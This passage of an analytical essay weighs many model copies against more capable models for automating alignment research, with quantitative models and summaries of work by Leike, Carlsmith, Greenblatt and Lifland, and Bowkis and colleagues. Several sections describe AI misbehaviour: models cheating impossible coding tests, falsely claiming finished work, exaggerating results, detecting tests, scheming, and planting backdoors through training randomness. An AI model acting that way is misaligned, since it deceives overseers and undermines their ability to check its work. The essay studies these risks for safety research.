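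The requirement is less extreme for a team. If 52 people each work 1,000 times as fast, in one week they do 52,000 weeks of work, or a thousand years. Leike's two figures are therefore compatible if the remaining 0.1% divides neatly among about 50 people. But the thousand years would be split into separate projects of at most 19 years each, which may not be enough if the problem needs one long line of research. In the essay's more realistic case, a paper takes 100 hours to write and people need an hour to review it, so the work goes only 100 times as fast.

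Amdahl's law assumes that researchers keep doing the same mixture of tasks. In practice they would do more of whatever became faster. If experiments took almost no time, a team might run a thousand before making one difficult decision, and perhaps decide better. The 2023 estimate suggests a model of this kind, in which AI systems take over one task after another and can then do as much of each as anyone wants. Progress could then exceed the limit in the table, but only where extra experiments can make up for scarce human judgement.

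### Diminishing returns to parallel work

Ten times as many researchers seldom get ten times as much done. They duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating, and those who join late get the less promising ideas. In a simple model of this, the rate of progress is proportional to $L^{\lambda}$, where *L* is the amount of research labour and λ is a number between zero and one. If λ is 1, a developer with 10,000 times the labour progresses 10,000 times as fast. The gain falls to about 630 times if λ is 0.7, 100 times if it is 0.5 and about 16 times if it is 0.3.

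Nobody knows the right value of λ for automated researchers. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland used 0.7 for an AI company that grows from 800 to 4,000 researchers and 0.3 for further growth to 200,000. They chose these values as a fairly severe allowance for the difficulty of using so many people, and did not derive them from data. It seems reasonable for λ to fall as the workforce grows, because a field has only so many separate questions to work on at once.

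Uncertainty about λ matters more than the error in the 2023 estimate. If λ is 0.5, tripling the number of researchers from 15,000 to 46,000 increases progress by only about 75%. But 46,000 AI researchers make 1,800 times as much progress as one if λ is 0.7, and 25 times as much if it is 0.3.

Diminishing returns also make speed more valuable than number. A researcher who works 15 times as fast avoids the duplicated work and meetings that come with adding researchers, so in this model he makes 15 times as much progress, at least until he has to wait for experiments. With λ at 0.5, 690,000 researchers at human speed make about 830 times as much progress as one person. The 46,000 who work at 15 times human speed make about 3,200 times as much with the same number of tokens, so a developer who could trade copies for speed at this rate should do so.

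### Waiting for experiments

A hypothetical project consists of 20 experiments, each of which depends on the one before. Each experiment takes a week to run, and people take two weeks to plan and analyse it, so they need 60 weeks for the whole project. AI researchers who think 15 times as fast would need just under 23 weeks, and even infinitely fast ones would need 20.

Extra copies could shorten the wait by running follow-up experiments before they know which ones they will need. If every experiment has three possible follow-ups, running four experiments in the first week covers the first two steps, and running 13 covers the first three. Covering all 20 steps in one week would take about 1.7 billion experiments. A more capable researcher might instead choose its experiments well enough to need only ten, which would halve the wait and use fewer chips.

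In the 2023 estimate, every chip runs AI researchers, which leaves none for the experiments they need to do. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that the researchers use a fifth of a company's computing power. Applying that share to the 2023 estimate would cut the number of researchers from 46,000 to 9,200. But with λ at 0.5, progress would fall by only about 55%, and the other four-fifths of the chips would be free for experiments.

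People disagree about how much computing alignment experiments need. A commenter on *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* points out that Anthropic justifies building frontier models partly by the need to do safety research on them. The commenter argues that if Anthropic is right, automated alignment research will need more and more computing for experiments, and adding researchers will not help much. This limit would not apply to theoretical work, or to experiments on small models if their results carried over to large ones.

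### Three imaginary companies

Greenblatt and Lifland's thought experiment varies the number, speed and quality of researchers together. It is about research on better algorithms for AI in general, not alignment, and compares three companies with the same total amount of computing. NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company. SlowCorp has fewer and less able researchers, who get only a week to work. AutomatedCorp has many excellent researchers who think 50 times as fast as people, so they get the equivalent of 50 years in one calendar year. The H100 in the table is an AI chip made by Nvidia.

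| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median of a leading AI company | A leading AI company after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
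| Chip-years for each year of a researcher's work | 650,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve much less than NormalCorp, even though both have the same computing power. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's total progress. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so they argue that it should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and their best guess is 20-fold. Anyone who thinks that limited computing power would prevent faster and better researchers from adding much to NormalCorp's progress should explain why slower and worse researchers would reduce it so much.

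Their own numbers still imply that computing power is a serious limit. With λ at 0.3, fifty times as many researchers would make progress about three times as fast. Fifty times the speed would multiply that by 50, for a total of about 160, before any gain from quality. A guess of 20 therefore means that the shortage of computing power removes at least seven-eighths of the potential gain. Speed accounts for far more of that potential gain than the number of researchers does.

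The effect of researcher quality is harder to isolate. SlowCorp loses its best people, while AutomatedCorp brings everyone else up to the level of the best. If most important ideas come from a few outstanding researchers, the loss hurts SlowCorp more than the improvement helps AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland considered giving AutomatedCorp some researchers who were better than any human, but decided this would make the comparison harder to imagine, so the thought experiment covers vertical scaling only up to the level of the best human experts. It also assumes that AutomatedCorp has overcome any lack of variety among its copies, which might otherwise make them worse than a group of people even if each copy was as good as any one person.

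The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a gain in labour matters as much as an equal loss. A farmer with too little water harvests much less wheat, but having 100 times as much water as the land needs adds very little. Companies may be in a similar position, since they presumably already spend their money where it helps most. Greenblatt and Lifland answer that the computing used for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, and progress has not depended on any narrow ratio of computing to people. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans and could raise the same objection about their own researchers. Unless there is reason to think that human speed is special, the aliens should gain about as much from moving up to human researchers as humans would from moving up to AutomatedCorp.

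A reader of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objected that total computing might be the wrong measure. The right one may be the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models, which has not grown ten-million-fold. The reader doubted that anyone could have invented today's reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, because it was too weak to learn reasoning skills.

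Greenblatt replied that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments at nearly full size. It might use about 1,000 times less training compute, a reduction he equated with a little over four years of algorithmic progress. This could work for a company that just wants a more capable system, but alignment researchers can't make the same choice because they have to deal with whatever models their company and its rivals build.

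### Many ideas or better ideas

More copies can also improve research by producing more ideas for a judge to choose from. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. On average, the best of ten ideas is then 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5, the best of 10,000 is 3.9 and the best of a million is 4.9. Each further increase in quality therefore takes more copies than the last, and nearly doubling the gain from 100 ideas takes 10,000 times as many ideas.

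These figures assume a judge that always recognises the best idea. With an imperfect judge, the idea with the highest score may have been partly lucky. If scores and quality both follow normal distributions, and the correlation between them is ρ, the expected quality of the winner is

$$E[\text{quality}] = \mu + \sigma \rho \, m_N,$$

where μ is the mean quality of the ideas, σ is their standard deviation and $m_N$ is the number of standard deviations by which the best of *N* exceeds the mean. A correlation of 0.5 halves the gain from having more ideas. The winner of a million is then only 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so a million ideas judged badly do no better than 100 judged perfectly.

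A more capable model raises μ, and this benefit doesn't depend on how good the judge is. Suppose a better model produces 100 ideas, and its average idea is one standard deviation better than a weaker model's. With a perfect judge, the weaker model needs about 2,600 ideas to do as well. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, it needs about 180,000. Poor judgement therefore favours vertical scaling, at least in this calculation, which assumes that the judge scores both models' ideas equally well. If the better model's ideas were harder to evaluate, ρ would be lower for them and some of the advantage would disappear.

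Copies of one model also tend to have similar ideas. If the quality of any two ideas has a correlation of 0.5, the gain from choosing the best one falls by about 30%, and a million such ideas are worth no more than about 2,000 independent ones. A developer could reduce the correlation by giving the copies different instructions or starting points, which would cost much less than running another million copies.

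The normal distribution may understate the value of having more copies. In many fields, a few ideas are worth more than all the others together. If the chance that an idea is worth more than some amount *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*², the best of *N* ideas is worth about √*N* times as much as a typical one. A developer with 10,000 times as many ideas would then have a best idea worth 100 times as much, the same result as when λ is 0.5. With even more extreme distributions, the value of the best idea rises almost in proportion to the number of ideas. The value of copies therefore depends partly on whether alignment needs many ordinary improvements or one rare insight that a copy could find by chance.

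### Arguments that number cannot replace ability

Nate Soares, a long-standing alignment researcher, has tried several ways of getting researchers to "stack", meaning that several people who can each lead research work in the same direction and finish much sooner as a result. All his attempts failed. If alignment depends on this kind of research, hiring four times as many leaders will not get it done in a quarter of the time.

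His critics reply that hardly any complex project speeds up in proportion to its staff. Nobody expects a million people to build a power station a thousand times as fast as a thousand people. Good researchers are also often inexperienced managers, so a few failed attempts are to be expected. The critics would rather have many small teams try different ideas, since one of them might make a breakthrough. This is the best-of-*N* case, and it can work even if nobody stacks. But an idea that takes five years of continuous thought to pay off will take five years however many teams are trying other ideas, unless the researchers think faster.

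Soares's experience with people may not apply to copies. Research leaders usually have their own views about what to do, which makes it hard to combine their efforts. A developer can start a thousand copies from the same notes and half-finished argument, so the copies should find it easier to agree on a direction. Greenblatt and Lifland allow for better coordination in their assumption that AI researchers work 50 times as fast. But copies that agree easily may also all follow the same mistaken idea.

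In the comments on *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, its author argues more generally that running multiple copies produces more work but not much better work. OpenAI got from GPT-3 to GPT-4 by training a new model, not by connecting copies of the old one, and the author considers GPT-4 more capable and more dangerous than ten copies of GPT-3.

The remark is probably true for ten copies. In the best-of-*N* model, they gain only 1.5 standard deviations even with a perfect judge, and a new generation of model may well gain more. It is less clear which would gain more when there are a million copies and a program can recognise success. No number of copies of GPT-3 would have helped on tasks it could not do at all, and it is hard to know in advance how much of alignment is like this for a human-level model. Another commenter argued that large numbers of copies could make a qualitative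 difference to what AI systems can do. One human-level system might find a serious software vulnerability every couple of months, while thousands of fast ones could find enough to break into almost anything.

Both arguments assume that the researchers' ability is the main obstacle to progress in alignment. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the main obstacles are structural and that progress depends on building institutions that can use automated research. It disputes the belief that alignment research will become more productive as models become more capable, and so keep pace with the risks. Based on that belief, some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of six to 12 months.

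If this is right, more intelligence alone will not solve the problem, and extra copies of the same model would not obviously solve it either. In terms of Amdahl's law, institutional work is in the part that AI systems do not speed up. Soares and the essay's author could still be right that more copies are a poor substitute for ability, but the choice between copies and ability would matter less than they think.

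The 2023 estimate lends the paper some support, since the 46,000 researchers exist only if a company stops improving its models and gives all its chips to alignment. The estimate's author says this might require strong support within the company, commitments made in advance or pressure from regulators, but a better model does not guarantee any of them.

The estimate also implies that a critical period would leave little time for anything that cannot go faster. At 15 times human speed, six to 12 months would give AI researchers the equivalent of seven and a half to 15 years to think, which might be enough for considerable progress. But a three-month training run would still take three months, so they could complete at most two to four in sequence. A company that first spent three months deciding whether to stop improving its models would use up a quarter to half of the period.

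## Theoretical arguments about which route keeps research checkable

Faster research is useful to a cautious developer only if someone can tell whether the results are right. Leike's plan relies on the claim that evaluating research is easier than producing it. If that is true of alignment research, people can leave most of the work to AI systems and spend their time on evaluation. Running more copies and using more capable models both make that evaluation harder, but in different ways.

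### Why checking may be easier than doing

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike gives examples from very different fields where judging something is easier than doing it. Most computer scientists believe there are many problems whose solutions computers can check quickly but not find quickly. Football fans who could never play professionally can tell which side is winning. A company can judge an employee's work in far less time than the work took.

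Leike's most relevant example is academic review. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes at least 1,000 hours to write, and that four reviewers spend a total of about 12 hours on it. Review committees still agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, which he considers a very high rate for so little effort.

The 77% agreement rate is less impressive after allowing for chance. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, two committees that decide at random will agree 62.5% of the time. At 77% agreement, each would reject 46% of the papers that the other accepted. The reviewers' decisions are clearly not random, and they agreed 94% of the time on accepting the most highly rated papers. But reviewers with the same blind spot will also agree, so agreement doesn't show that they are right.

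Leike lists some exceptions. For example, it is easier to write a signature than to tell whether one is genuine. For alignment, the most important exception is work whose author wants to hide a flaw. A malicious AI system could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour with a secret trigger, just by controlling the random numbers used in a model's training. A reviewer who did not know this was possible would miss it. Reviewers may also have to judge suspicious code without running it, and Leike thinks it could then be easier to rewrite the code than to find the flaw.

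A commenter on *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment* argues that evaluation can fail without any malice, because developers who select proposals that look promising to a human reviewer also select ones that fool the reviewer. Leike accepts that any measure of research quality can break down under this kind of pressure, but he expects some measures to be useful for a while. He adds that if people can't recognise a good solution, human researchers have a problem too, because whoever finds one won't be able to convince anyone else. This is a good reason to hope that evaluation is easier, but not evidence that it is. Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that people also have an advantage when they evaluate each other's work, because they often have good reason to think that a colleague is honestly trying to get things right.

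How well reviewers can evaluate research depends on what they can compare its claims with. Some research, which Carlsmith calls "number go up", aims only to improve a score, such as how rarely a model cheats. Empirical alignment research, which he compares to normal science, often has no single score, but experimental results still constrain its claims. It has an advantage over biology because researchers can look inside a model and run experiments at the speed of a computer.

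Conceptual research addresses questions that neither experiments nor proofs can settle by the time someone has to judge the answer. Carlsmith's typical examples are philosophy and predictions about the distant future. In alignment, it includes describing new threats and making the overall argument that a model is safe. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it does not count as conceptual research in this sense, because other physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Leike agrees that conceptual alignment work is hard to judge. The best available sign of progress is whether other researchers think there has been any, and they mostly disagree.

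### Too much to read or too hard to judge

Many simple reports can take as long to check as a few difficult ones. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model write one report each, and each report takes two hours to check. A more capable model writes 50 reports, each of which takes 40 hours to check. Both sets need 2,000 hours of checking, about a year's work for one person.

A developer with 100 reviewers could get through the 1,000 short reports in 20 hours. If one person has to follow each whole argument, the 50 long reports would take 40 hours, with half the reviewers idle. With 1,000 reviewers, the short reports would take two hours and the long ones would still take 40.

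The short reports are also easier to sample. In 200 hours, reviewers can read 100 of them but only five of the long ones. If a tenth of the reports in each pile are flawed, the 100 short reports will almost certainly include some flawed ones and give a fair idea of how common they are, but there is a 58% chance that the five long reports will include none.

A sample shows how common errors are but will usually miss any particular one. If the safety of the next model depends on a single report with a fatal mistake, reading a tenth of either pile gives a 10% chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore most useful for work where a few mistakes do little harm.

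Some work may also be impossible to check, however much time is available. Carlsmith imagines a huge team of ordinary people, hired online for small tasks, trying to evaluate new research in string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics. Dividing the job into small pieces would probably not help them much. Professional string theorists might be equally lost if an AI system produced superhuman string theory.

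Leike discusses a similar case, in which an AI system is excellent at predicting biological processes but can't explain them to people. It might design a new drug that people could test only by running trials, which would miss side effects that took a very long time to appear.

Leike would reject work that a model can't support with evidence. Suppose a model writes a program that relies on its guess that some large number is prime. A reviewer, or another AI system helping the reviewer, can notice the missing evidence and reject the program, even if the guess is correct. This protects the developer, but it also discards some correct guesses. Under this rule, extra ability is useful only if the model can turn it into evidence that people or trusted tools can check.

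AI can more easily help people check a large number of simple reports. Leike told Filan that he wanted to train critics, models that point out flaws in another model's work, so that a person only has to decide whether each flaw is real. In one OpenAI study, people found 50% more flaws with a critic's help. However, the task was not difficult for people, and a critic that is a copy of the AI researcher may overlook the same flaws.

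### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

The arithmetic so far favours running more copies, because people can divide many simple reports among themselves. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because automated research could produce a convincing but catastrophically wrong case that the next model is safe, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone.

They care about the overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming, based on all the available research. A developer needs this estimate to be both low and calibrated, so that if many models are given a 1% chance of scheming, about one in 100 of them is scheming. If the next model will also do alignment research, the assessment has to cover whether people will be able to judge that model's work.

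If the researchers fail to align the next model and know it, they can stop. It is more dangerous if they wrongly think they have succeeded. In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake, because they could discover it only when a dangerous model is released.

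Human researchers make mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect those of AI researchers to be harder to catch. They do not compare the two routes, but the reasons affect them differently:

| Reason | Effect of more copies | Effect of a more capable model |
|---|---|---|
| There is more research to review | Worse | Better if it produces fewer reports |
| AI researchers share weights, data and training | Worse if people treat the copies' agreement as independent evidence | Still a problem |
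| Training rewards work that looks right to people | Worse if people pick the most convincing of many results | Worse if the model gets better at looking right |
| AI mistakes do not resemble human ones | More of them in total | Perhaps fewer, but possibly stranger |
| People may be unable to follow the arguments | Little direct effect | Worse |

A larger volume of research contains more errors, and it also rushes reviewers, who are then less likely to notice any given error. Training for human approval can do damage at any volume, because if people reward work that seems right to them, the errors that survive will be the ones they tend to miss. A developer who asks 1,000 copies of a model for an answer and keeps the most convincing one makes this problem worse.

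Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent making a mistake unlike those humans make. It writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called scheming_test.py, so the model can tell from the filename that it is being tested. A reviewer could easily fix this but might not think to look for it. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they could detect a test in ways that no person would check.

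Today's models already misrepresent their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time, according to company reports from April 2026 that Bowkis and colleagues cite. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that exaggerate what they have done and fail to mention problems, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. This is a reason to give copies small tasks where possible. These errors are only indirect evidence for the argument, though, because people caught them.

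Errors could also spread between studies. People currently design most of the measures that automated researchers try to score well on. If the agents start to design their own, a flaw in one measure will affect every later study that uses it, and reviewers could check each of those studies carefully without finding the source of the problem.

### Ten papers with one assumption

Papers with no mistakes can still lead to the wrong conclusion when taken together. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide some evidence that the next model is not scheming. Anyone who treats them as independent will conclude that the risk is low. But all ten might depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, such as the idea that training selects one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate from human writing. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers could be misleading.

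Suppose, for illustration, that the developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and that each of ten papers reports a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, together they favour safety by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to one, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

Now suppose that there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence either way. The chance of scheming is then

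$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 0.051,$$

or about 5%, roughly 50 times the first estimate. Another ten papers based on the same theory would barely change this. They would reduce the first term almost to zero and leave the second at 5%, while a developer who thought that all 20 papers were independent would put the risk at about one in a million. More copies can therefore make the developer much more confident without making the model any safer.

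The developer would do better to have a few copies test the theory itself, but first someone has to notice that all the papers depend on it. Some dependencies are obvious, such as when two papers use the same technique for looking inside a model. Others are unknown and can change between generations of models. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every earlier paper that assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at the same time. A large step in ability makes such surprises more likely.

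An agent could pick out the few most important papers, so that people would have less evidence to combine. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people would then have to trust the agent's judgement of which papers matter.

### How many opinions a thousand copies amount to

A developer might instead ask many copies to judge the same evidence and take the average. How much this helps depends on how similar their errors are. Suppose that *n* copies each estimate the same quantity. Their errors average zero over many questions and have variance σ², and any two copies' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

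$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]}{n}.$$

The average of *m* independent estimates would have variance σ²/*m*. The copies are therefore equivalent to

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent opinions. With 1,000 copies and a correlation of 0.2, this is 1,000/200.8, or about five. However large *n* becomes, the number can never exceed 1/ρ.

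| Correlation between errors | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.98 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

The correlations in the table are invented, and only experiments can measure the real ones. At a correlation of 0.2, ten copies provide most of the possible benefit, and the next 990 add the equivalent of less than one and a half independent opinions. Reducing the correlation to 0.05 would help far more than adding any number of copies.

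The formula applies to judgements about one question, so 1,000 copies can still do more research than five by writing different programs or running different experiments. The formula is also optimistic in some ways. If every copy tends to underestimate risk, averaging more copies does not remove that bias. The formula also considers only correlations between pairs, but Bowkis and colleagues note that groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated.

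### What variety and human reviewers can repair

The developer can give copies different instructions, so that one looks for evidence that the model is safe while another tries to show that it is dangerous. The developer can also warn every copy about a shared error once someone has noticed it. But all the copies have the same weights, so any error that appears regardless of instructions will remain, and the developer may not know about it.

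Using a second model changes the weights as well. Suppose 500 copies of one model work alongside 500 copies of another, and errors within each group have a correlation of 0.2. If errors in the two groups are unrelated, the 1,000 copies count as almost ten independent opinions, twice as many as before. If the correlation between the groups is 0.1, they count as only 6.6. Models from different companies may still make similar errors, since developers use similar data and training methods. Bowkis and colleagues point out that models trained with the same reward model, a system that scores answers during training, take on its biases.

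Human reviewers could add more variety than a second AI model. In the formula, one person who is as accurate as a copy but makes unrelated errors adds one full opinion to the existing five, while a million more copies of the same model add almost nothing. This is a good reason to keep people involved even when they are slower and no better than the AI system.

But reviewers' errors may be less independent than they seem. If the copies learned from human approval, they will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers overlook. Reviewers also share biases. Developers can choose and train reviewers carefully, or have groups of experts compare their judgements over several rounds, but Bowkis and colleagues expect that these methods won't be enough for the hardest questions.

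### The case for a more capable model

The same formula can also support vertical scaling. If a more capable model's typical error is half as large, a single copy's error has a variance of σ²/4. Averaging 1,000 copies of the weaker model, whose errors have a correlation of 0.2, gives a variance of about σ²/5. A single copy of the better model is almost as accurate as the 1,000 weaker copies combined, and people have only one chain of reasoning to read.

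A more capable model should also make fewer careless mistakes, such as bugs in its code or experiments without a proper comparison, but the developer is still worse off if more errors get past the reviewers. Suppose that 20% of the weaker model's reports contain a serious error and reviewers catch 90% of these errors, so that 2% of its reports contain an error nobody has noticed. If 5% of the better model's reports contain a serious error and reviewers catch only half of them, the figure is 2.5%.

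Better explanations could keep the detection rate high. A capable model might break its argument into simple steps, point out the weakest one and suggest an experiment to test it. Whether it does so depends on its training as well as its ability. OpenAI studied a related question by measuring what Leike calls the discriminator-critique gap. Researchers add a subtle flaw to an answer and train a model to tell the flawed version from the original, which shows how well it can detect the flaw. They then ask the model to criticise the answer and see how often it mentions the flaw. The gap between detecting and mentioning flaws was surprisingly small, which is encouraging, but it did not shrink as models got larger. Larger models may have detected more flaws, but they were no better at reporting the ones they could detect.

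In formal mathematics, reviewers can verify a model's answer without relying on its explanation. Leike's example of a fairly safe but useful AI system takes a precise mathematical statement and produces a proof or a counterexample. A separate program can then check every step of the proof, even if that program is less capable than the system and no person could have found the proof. For this kind of work, a more capable model can solve harder problems without making the answers harder to trust.

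Formal verification requires stating mathematically what people care about, which is difficult. A proof might establish that a program never writes to a certain file, but there is no agreed mathematical definition of an honest AI system. People have to decide whether the statement in the proof captures what they want, and that decision is conceptual. A developer could end up with a correct proof of the wrong statement. Leike told Filan that some formal verification of superintelligent systems would be exciting, but he did not know what was possible.

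### When many copies are as hard to follow as one superhuman system

The example of 1,000 short reports assumed that a person can check each one separately. In practice, researchers build on earlier work, and copies that work much faster than people could soon build up a long chain of results. If each report depends on three earlier ones, a report with five layers of work behind it could rest on up to 363 earlier reports. At two hours each, checking it and all of them would take 728 hours, or more than four months of full-time work. A reviewer could skip the earlier reports and trust whoever checked them, but the case for the new report would then depend partly on that trust.

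The copies might also develop ideas unfamiliar to people. Bowkis and colleagues expect the first AI-written safety assessments to resemble human ones and later ones to drift towards different concepts and structures. A large group of human-level researchers could therefore become as hard to follow as a single superhuman one.

Methods that divide a difficult judgement into easier ones only partly solve this. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim until a person has only one small point to settle. This can work when the claim follows logically from a series of steps. But a safety assessment combines many uncertain findings that may all be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods have no satisfactory way to combine such findings. Someone still has to make the fuzzy judgement of how relevant each experiment is.

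One proposal is for agents to regularly replace a large body of research with a few new studies that contain its main lessons, so that people have much less to check. To measure how well this works, a separate agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. However, an agent with the same weights as the original researchers might guess the conclusions because it shares their assumptions. Its predictions would then score best where those assumptions most needed testing.

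Copies still have the advantage that a person who doubts a particular step in their work can usually check it, provided that the copies write in terms people understand. A superhuman system's individual steps may be beyond everyone's understanding. Even with copies, though, the person has to know which step to check.

### Using checkable research to improve the rest

Carlsmith is more optimistic, because he thinks the research people can evaluate will help them evaluate the rest. He distinguishes judging a piece of work directly from judging the process that produced it. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed alibi partly because it is consistent and partly because the suspect does not seem capable of inventing it. The same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, developers can have more confidence in research they can only partly check if they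 have good reason to trust the model that did it.

Copies have an advantage on this second kind of evidence. The developer can learn a lot about the other 999 copies by studying one thoroughly, as long as they all work under similar conditions, whereas a more capable model needs new tests.

Carlsmith proposes automating empirical alignment research first, then using a great deal of it to improve both kinds of evaluation. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with the model's help. They could add subtle mistakes to philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help readers spot them. They could check predictions against events that happened after a model's training data ends. All of these experiments have known answers, so many copies of a model could try different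 evaluation methods without a person judging every attempt.

Other experiments would study how a model behaves as its tasks get harder. If people can evaluate physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not at the third, they can train a model on the first level and see how well it does on the second. Success would be some evidence that a model trained on both levels would do well on the third. The copies could also work on methods for looking inside a model to see whether it is trying to answer honestly.

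Bowkis and colleagues object that people can't directly measure how well a model does on a task they can't evaluate. A model that predicts the results of existing honesty tests may still be bad at designing a new one, and if the existing tests are flawed, practice on them could teach the model the wrong thing. The step from the second level to the third may also differ from the step before it, for example because people stop noticing a certain kind of mistake at the third level.

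They nevertheless recommend some very similar experiments, including tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, and finished research projects that a model has not seen. These would at least show which evaluation methods fail even when the answer is known. It is harder to tell what success would mean for conceptual alignment research. String theorists can confirm that outsiders have reached the right result, but no similar group of experts already knows how to align a superintelligence. Carlsmith agrees that the fields most similar to conceptual alignment research are also the hardest to use for these tests, though he thinks philosophers agree well enough about what makes a good argument to provide some material.

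Carlsmith is aiming only for research at the level of top human experts, which should be much easier to evaluate than superhuman work. That is a reason to run many copies of a model at that level before moving to a more capable one. The plan becomes much riskier if the copies are scheming, because they could behave well on problems with known answers and differently on the rest. Carlsmith would then rely on them, if at all, mainly for empirical or formal work that people can check without trusting the model, and use that work to find a way to rule out scheming in later models.

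## Experiments with teams of automated alignment researchers

Carlsmith would start with empirical research because people can check it. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic twice had teams of AI copies do this kind of research and scored every result automatically. The copies outscored human researchers both times, although the humans had less freedom or fewer attempts.

### Nine copies and one score

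In April, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using only a weak model as its teacher. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose small open models, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion, so that each training run would take less than two hours.

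The copies worked mainly on predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The teacher labels many examples, some of them wrongly, and the student trains on those labels. A student that simply imitates the teacher will repeat its mistakes, so to do better it has to draw on things it already knows and the teacher does not. The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how well a training method achieves this:

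$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{strong}} - a_{\text{weak}}},$$

where *a* is the student's accuracy with the new method, $a_{\text{weak}}$ is the teacher's accuracy and $a_{\text{strong}}$ is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right and correct labels would bring the student to 80%, a method that brings it to 75% has a PGR of 0.75. A method that leaves the student worse than its teacher scores below zero.

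Each copy had its own workspace, and all nine shared a forum for findings and a store for code. The correct answers stayed on a separate server, which returned a score when a copy sent in its predictions. The copies could work in any order. In earlier trials, a fixed sequence of steps had made the results worse, because the copies had to start full training runs before they had used small experiments to test the assumption behind an idea.

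Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine copies reached 0.97 within five days. The copies worked for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. But the people were adjusting existing methods, while the copies were free to invent new ones, so the difference in scores is an imperfect measure of who is better at research.

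Several of the copies' ideas are easy to explain. One method, with a PGR of 0.75, kept only the half of the examples whose labels best matched how the student grouped similar texts. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated when the teacher was likely to be wrong and relied more on the student's predictions in those cases. Wen and colleagues had expected some of the successful directions to fail. They spent far less time understanding and checking the solutions than they would have needed to come up with them, which supports Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than production, at least for research whose result is a score.

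To see whether the discoveries worked elsewhere, the researchers applied two of the methods to tasks in which the student judges answers to mathematics and coding problems. They adjusted the settings but not the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which Anthropic notes is still double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. It relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker on coding.

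A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using the infrastructure Anthropic uses to train its products, produced a gain of half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method tested as the most effective one, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that scored 0.78, so they apparently did not test the 0.97 method on this infrastructure. They suspect the gain was small because they used a simple way of reading the model's preferences. They also warn that the copies' ideas tend to exploit features of the specific models and data they worked with.

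### How copies converged on the same ideas

The 0.97 came from a team in which each copy had a different starting direction. These directions were deliberately vague, for example to use tools for looking inside a model or to give some training examples more weight. A second team of nine had no directions, and its copies soon settled on a few approaches, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. This team still reached a little under 0.7, almost three times the human baseline, but it improved more slowly than the first.

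To measure the variety of ideas, the researchers had Claude sort them into 11 families and calculated the Shannon entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

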